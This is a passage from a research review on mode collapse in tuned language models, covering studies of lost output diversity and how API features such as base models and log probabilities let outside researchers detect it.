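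*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, typically about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that because they share a topic and a format.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So part of the effect remains, but it is much smaller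 than the original comparison implied.

In the critique, Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, so there was no sign that these models avoided the problem. This is only a rough comparison over time, because the prompts differed from those in the earlier study and companies had released stronger models by the end of 2026.

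Of the 750 answers that gave metaphors for time, 80.5 percent used a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of metaphors, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among answers that settled on one, 85.1 percent chose the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so this example overstates the overall lack of variety.

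Neither study established how varied people's answers would be. Many people might also choose the river, which is an ancient metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### A narrow default or a lost ability

These studies mostly measure what a model does by default, which may be much narrower than what it can do. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested this by asking three models for a different answer each time, with the earlier answers still in the conversation. The models' variety then roughly matched that of the eight people. Rewording the request or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. A model that recommends the same car every time can therefore often name others, but only when asked for a different one.

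Stronger training can also damage the ability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained models toward one side of disagreements about values. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect different values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of opposing values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

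The models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. As training continued, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this worse.

To find out why, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given value. The models' ability to identify the correct answer fell along with their ability to follow instructions. When a model failed to answer from the other side, it had usually also failed to identify which answer that side would give. Less often, it could identify the answer but refused to give it.

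They then trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. Both recognition and instruction-following rose from near zero to over 90 percent, and the models largely kept their trained default. This shows that developers can restore flexibility without removing a default they want.

The models may have retained information about the other side's beliefs even though they failed the recognition test. The test used new questions but kept the two-answer format of the training, so a model that had learned always to pick the trained side's answer would fail even if it retained that information. In support of this reading, some models that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. The recognition and instruction prompts also had similar wording, so practice on one could have helped with the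 other. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and do not claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of flexibility.

The experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but it isn't evidence of what has happened to commercial models. Developers usually train models for many goals and on many kinds of data at once, and few would train a model to give the individualist answer to every question.

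### Counting only usable answers

Because random text is extremely varied but useless, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted variety only among good answers in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. Their results favor tuned models. They gave models from the Llama and Tulu families 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described some input, such as lists of four numbers, and asked for any function that processes it.

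They sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if they produced the same outputs, even if their code differed. This comparison avoids relying on embeddings or another model's ratings.

Tuned models had more variety than base models by this measure, and models trained with reinforcement learning had more than those with only supervised fine-tuning. But the base models usually scored higher than the preference-trained ones on ordinary measures of variety that ignore quality, such as embedding distance.

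A tuned model can repeat itself far more than a base model and still produce more distinct valid programs. Suppose that in 32 attempts, a base model writes 8 valid programs that do 7 different things, while a tuned model writes 28 that do 12 different things. Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at valid programs alone. The preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the supervised ones, but they wrote enough additional valid programs to end up with more distinct ones.

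These results are consistent with what Karouzos and colleagues found for Olmo 3, whose correct answers also became more alike. One study measures how alike the good answers are, while the other measures how many different good answers a user gets from a fixed number of attempts. If a program can discard bad answers with little computation, the user can generate more answers. Shypula and colleagues found that small models, down to about 500 million parameters, often produced the largest number of distinct programs for their size.

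Their evidence on fiction is weaker. For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini judged both the quality of the stories and their similarity. The score for a pair of stories was:

score = quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity)

Two tuned stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32, while two base stories with a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.20. Tuned models won by this measure, but the result depends on how heavily the measure weights quality and how the judge rates it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that language models rate text like their own more highly, which would favor tuned models. But the people who rated West and Potts's poems also tended to prefer the tuned models' work, so the judge's bias probably isn't the whole explanation.

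### Where the loss has a cost

Variety is usually a fault when a factual question has one right answer. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues note that medical and legal uses depend on consistent answers, but they consider recommendations a harder case. One person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably name the same one each time, while a group would name many. A model that answers consistently may therefore be no more repetitive than a sensible person, yet still give millions of people the same view.

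Lost variety matters little when someone needs a single random number, because a model can call an ordinary random-number generator. It matters more in simulated surveys, because the differences between people are part of what the researcher wants to measure. Skobelev and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on real survey answers can correct the overall spread, but this requires the human data that simulation was meant to replace.

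In fiction and brainstorming, an individual user may not notice the loss of variety, because someone who asks for one story can't tell that other people received nearly the same one. There is some evidence that the sameness carries over into people's own writing. According to Shypula and colleagues, a study by Padmakumar and He found that essays written with help from an RLHF model were less varied than essays written with help from a base model.

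Variety also matters when a model makes several attempts at a hard problem. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. On a single attempt, both have an average success rate of 50 percent. With eight attempts per problem, the first model has a 99.6 percent chance of solving each one, while the second still solves only one of the two. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found this kind of loss during supervised fine-tuning. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognize the right answer, for instance by running a program's tests.

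## What could API access reveal that other ways of finding faults did not?

API access let people outside OpenAI see how likely a model was to give other answers, and compare a tuned model with an untuned one. People using a chatbot usually saw one answer at a time. OpenAI's staff could run the same tests as API users, but the tests they published mostly dealt with other questions. The API did not show how OpenAI had trained a model, so outsiders could document mode collapse in text-davinci-002 and still blame the wrong training method. OpenAI has since withdrawn most of the API features that made the outsiders' tests possible.

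### Laboratories, API users and chatbot users

| | Laboratory staff | API users in 2022 | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was looking | Researchers, engineers and hired labelers | Developers, researchers and writers who paid by the token | The general public |
| What they could see | Training data and methods, every version of a model, all token probabilities | Base and tuned models, many answers to one prompt, the likeliest tokens' probabilities | Finished answers, usually one at a time |
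| What they could miss | Behavior on prompts that nobody thought to test | Training data and methods, versions that OpenAI did not sell | Probabilities, the base model, other people's answers |

OpenAI's staff could see everything an API user could, so access alone doesn't explain why outsiders gave the fuller public account. The groups were also looking for different things. The labelers who ranked InstructGPT's answers saw four to nine answers to each prompt, and may well have noticed when several were alike. But a ranking records only which answers a labeler prefers, so it doesn't show whether nine good answers all follow one template.

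Users may also notice a model's habits before its developers do. Branwen recalled that when ChatGPT turned out to rhyme fluently, OpenAI's Jan Leike said on Twitter that he knew nothing about the improvement.

A chatbot has far more users than an API, but each chatbot user has little chance of spotting a repeated answer. In the joke study by Jentzsch and Kersting, over 90 percent of ChatGPT's jokes were the same 25. If those 25 had been equally common, a user who asked for a joke in two separate conversations would have had about a 3 percent chance of getting the same one twice. The user would have needed seven conversations for an even chance of any repeat. Asking again within one conversation is a poor test because the earlier jokes are part of the model's input, which can make it less likely to repeat them.

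Chatbot users can find mode collapse if they look for it, as Jentzsch and Kersting did by asking for a joke many times. But without a base model for comparison, users can't tell how much of the repetition comes from tuning.

### The features that mattered

Most importantly, OpenAI sold access to a base model, davinci, alongside the tuned one. Without davinci, janus could not have known whether a strong preference for 97 was common to language models in general. The comparison could also show that tuning had not caused a behavior. When the Conjecture researchers gave davinci the story about LaMDA's lawyer, the lawyer often left in its continuations too.

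The API's log probabilities let users see rare alternatives. A user needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an option with a probability of 0.1 percent at least once. One API request could show that option's probability directly, as long as it was among the most likely tokens. Log probabilities also let janus see that text-davinci-002 had reordered the random numbers, which was evidence against a simple drop in temperature.

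Repeated sampling was cheap. According to Conjecture's post, a single API request could return several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's record of retired models, *Deprecations*, lists text-davinci-002 at $20 per million tokens, so a hundred answers of 50 tokens each cost ten cents.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) showed what an API user can do with sampling alone. Hamilton asked three tuned OpenAI models for stories told by different kinds of author, varying the author's gender, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation, the audience, and the type of story. Each request was phrased in two ways, which brought the total to 1,458 stories per model and 4,374 in all. The stories from text-davinci-003 would have cost less than $12 at $20 per million tokens, since none could exceed 400 tokens.

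Software then grouped the stories by shared vocabulary. Most stories from the two older models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, did not fit into any coherent group. Those from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, formed many groups, including one marked by the words "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing in its stories, whatever kind of author Hamilton asked for.

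This is reasonable evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo produced more uniform stories than the older models. Hamilton claims in the abstract that collapse increased with each version, but the results don't clearly separate the two older models. Software of this kind may also fail to group stories because they are incoherent, a risk with an early model. Hamilton didn't test a base model, and so could not measure what tuning had removed.

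The last useful feature was free-form completion. The early API continued whatever text it received, including an unfinished sentence or an answer that the user had rewritten. Janus's random-number prompts and the test for attractors both depended on this. In an ordinary chat window, the user can only send a new message. The chat format can also narrow a model's answers by itself, and a user who can't remove the format can't measure that effect.

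### What the API hid

API users could not see the tuning data, the labelers' ratings or the versions of a model between training stages. They also could not repeat OpenAI's training with one step changed, which is the most direct way to test a suspected cause.

Outside users could have tested whether supervised fine-tuning alone can cause mode collapse, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning for davinci. InstructGPT's supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. At OpenAI's 2023 price of $30 per million training tokens, training davinci on that many 200-token answers would have cost about $78 per pass. If the fine-tuned model had developed a favorite random number, that would have shown that supervised fine-tuning can be enough. The users would have had to write or collect the answers themselves, and OpenAI did not list code-davinci-002 among the models that customers could fine-tune.

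API access was also of limited use for questions about what happens inside a model. Christiano suggested that a base model may already look ahead to a few coherent ways a text could continue, and that tuning teaches it to concentrate on them. He thought outsiders could test this with API access alone. Branwen doubted it, because the API would report a high probability for a rhyming word whether a tuned model planned its rhymes more thoroughly than a base model or planned just as much and dropped every continuation that didn't rhyme. He thought the question better suited to interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings and therefore needs its weights.

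### Tracing a model to its base

API users worked out some hidden facts. In February 2023, janus found a way to link tuned models to their base models, using strings that made the models behave strangely. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", which OpenAI's models had treated as a single token since GPT-2. When asked to repeat it, the models produced unrelated words.

Different families of models answered with different words. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread, code-davinci-002 often answered "distribute" or "disperse". ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse". Tuned models from before GPT-3.5 behaved completely differently. Tuning data would hardly ever contain the string that prompted these answers, so models that respond to it in the same way probably share a base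 model.

The same responses look like a small case of mode collapse, because the base model used both words and each tuned model settled on one. The thread gives no counts, so this is only suggestive.

By then OpenAI had named code-davinci-002 as the base of text-davinci-002, so the test confirmed a published fact for that pair, which makes it a useful check on the method. The method can identify a model's ancestry but not how the model was tuned. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both gave words that their base model used, although OpenAI had trained the first with FeedME and the second with RLHF.

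### How far outside janus was

Janus was outside OpenAI but had connections in the field. Two collaborators on a related project contributed ideas and experiments, and janus discussed the work with people at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The post's wedding party example also came through a personal contact, as janus learned of it from Christiano. An ordinary API customer would probably not have heard about it.

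These contacts did not prevent the mistake about RLHF, and the main experiments did not depend on them. Anyone with an API account could ask text-davinci-002 for a random number and look at the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

### Whether ChatGPT's users would have found it anyway

OpenAI released ChatGPT only 22 days after janus's post and about ten weeks after Alexander's account. In the spring of 2023, Branwen wrote in a comment on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that everyone who generated more than a few poems seemed to remark on how narrow they were. Users would therefore very probably have noticed some form of mode collapse without janus.

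If people had studied only ChatGPT, they would have had less reason to question the theory that RLHF causes mode collapse. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so its poems fitted the theory. Text-davinci-002 was harder to reconcile with the theory, because it had collapsed without reinforcement learning in its final tuning. Without that example, people might have taken much longer to suspect supervised fine-tuning.

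The API comparison was also possible only for a limited time. Once text-davinci-003 came out on 28 November 2022, outsiders could test a base model, a FeedME model and an RLHF model with the same origin. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the base model, code-davinci-002, on 23 March, which left 115 days for the full comparison. The Conjecture re-test appeared on the day of the announcement. OpenAI also lists code-davinci-002 among the models it shut down on 4 January 2024, so some users may have kept access for longer.

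Mode collapse was also unusually easy to see in poems, since anyone can tell that a poem rhymes. Branwen warned that it gets harder to see as a model's writing improves, because a reader would have to know every genre to notice which ones the model avoids. Image-generation researchers use the Fréchet inception distance to compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, but Branwen knew of nobody applying an equivalent measure to creative writing by language models.

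### From a forum post to academic papers

Janus's post reached researchers quickly. In February and March 2023, it was linked in forum posts about research on training models with human preferences and with written feedback. Conjecture also posted its re-test on LessWrong, saying that the forum lets researchers share less polished results sooner than a journal would, and asked readers to look for evidence against the results. Readers soon pointed out that the test used the wrong base model.

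Kirk and colleagues at University College London, Meta and Oxford later cited the post in a conference paper as speculation about how the steps of RLHF might affect diversity. They also cited studies by Khalifa and colleagues and by Perez and colleagues, which had measured a loss of diversity in particular settings. The paper's wording covers every step of RLHF, including supervised fine-tuning, so the citation remained fair after janus's correction.

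They trained their own summarization models from LLaMA rather than trying to reproduce the results on OpenAI's models, so they knew the data and could compare one training stage with the next. They needed this control over training to answer the question the forum post had raised.

In 2024, Hamilton wrote that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had yet reported mode collapse in language models in the literature. The paper cites neither janus's post nor the study by Kirk and colleagues. Hamilton's result therefore looks like a rediscovery, which is some evidence that the academic work would have happened without the forum post, though perhaps later.

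There is no clear record that OpenAI formally replied to the post. Leike informally answered a reader's question about the source of the FeedME samples. OpenAI published its model index about three weeks after the post, but it had promised in January to describe its training method, so the timing doesn't show that the post prompted the index. If OpenAI changed its training without announcing it, the public record would not show the change.

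OpenAI now acknowledges a related problem. *Using GPT-6*, its guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It suggests a prompt that tells the model to avoid several stock sentence patterns and words such as "delve" and "foster". Such a prompt may change the phrasing, but it doesn't widen the range of ideas, and developers have to know that the problem exists before adding it. Researchers at Meta have gone further with the training methods DivPO and DARLING, but they were responding to loss of diversity in general.

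### What OpenAI's API shows in late 2026

An outsider could no longer run most of janus's tests on a leading OpenAI model.

| | text-davinci-002 in late 2022 | GPT-6 Astra in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base models on the same API | davinci and code-davinci-002 | None |
| Log probabilities | For the likeliest tokens | Not available |
| Temperature | Adjustable | Not adjustable |
| Unfinished text from the user | The model continues it | The model replies to it as a message |
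| Repeated sampling | Possible | Possible |

OpenAI withdrew its base models in stages. When it announced the end of code-davinci-002, a commenter on the Conjecture re-test wrote that the company apparently would not offer GPT-4's base model through the API either. OpenAI lists no GPT-4 base model among its retired products. In July 2023, it labeled its free-form completion service "legacy" and said it had no plans to publicly release new models through it, apart from replacements for older ones. The last two base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, shut down on 28 September 2026, according to endoflife.date, which tracks when products lose support.

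Log probabilities became scarcer as OpenAI moved to reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dated the change to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. According to OpenAI's guide, developers must remove the temperature and log probability settings from any GPT-6 request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, which implies that these three still accept the settings when reasoning is off. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November.

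Even a permitted request for alternative tokens may fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, users tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token, but GPT-5.2 produced a server error when a user asked for two or more. One user got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from its smaller version. Without the alternatives, a user can see that the chosen token was likely but not what else the model might have written.

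Log probabilities would also mean less for a reasoning model. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over all the hidden working z that could come before it:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

When a model writes out working before it answers, an API that reported log probabilities for the visible answer would show only how likely that answer was given one piece of working. Suppose the model picks a number from 1 to 100 uniformly at random in its working and then writes it down with near certainty. The entropy calculated from the reported probabilities would be close to zero, but the answers across many requests would have 6.64 bits of entropy. Repeated sampling is therefore the better test for these models, even if log probabilities are available.

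Outsiders are also losing the ability to fine-tune OpenAI's models. Dierking and colleagues used fine-tuning in 2026 to show how one-sided training affects GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI closed the service to new organizations in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. It plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini eight days later.

These are OpenAI's terms, and what Anthropic or Google offers may differ. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that log probabilities seemed to be unavailable for every model they tried, including gemini-2.0-flash. One person's experience with an older model is weak evidence about Gemini 4.

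### What open models can replace

With models whose weights anyone can download, researchers regain the features that OpenAI withdrew. They can calculate the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so they need not estimate an upper limit for the entropy, as the Conjecture researchers had to. They can also choose any temperature, remove the chat format and keep a copy that no company can retire. Hamilton recommended open models for this last reason, knowing that OpenAI was about to shut down some of the study's three models, all of which are now gone from the API.

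Researchers can't tell how a model became narrow from its downloadable weights alone. In August 2025, OpenAI released only the post-trained versions of its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so there is no official base model to compare them with. Olmo 3 is more useful because its documented training data and saved versions let Karouzos and colleagues measure the loss of diversity at each stage of training.

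Results from Olmo 3 can't identify the cause of collapse in a closed model. Even two lines trained from the same Olmo base lost most of their variety at different stages, and a commercial model may differ from both in its size, data, raters and training methods. Open models can show which causes are possible and how large their effects can be. An outsider can sample GPT-6 Astra repeatedly to check for the same fault, but tracing it to a stage of training would require records and saved versions that only OpenAI holds.
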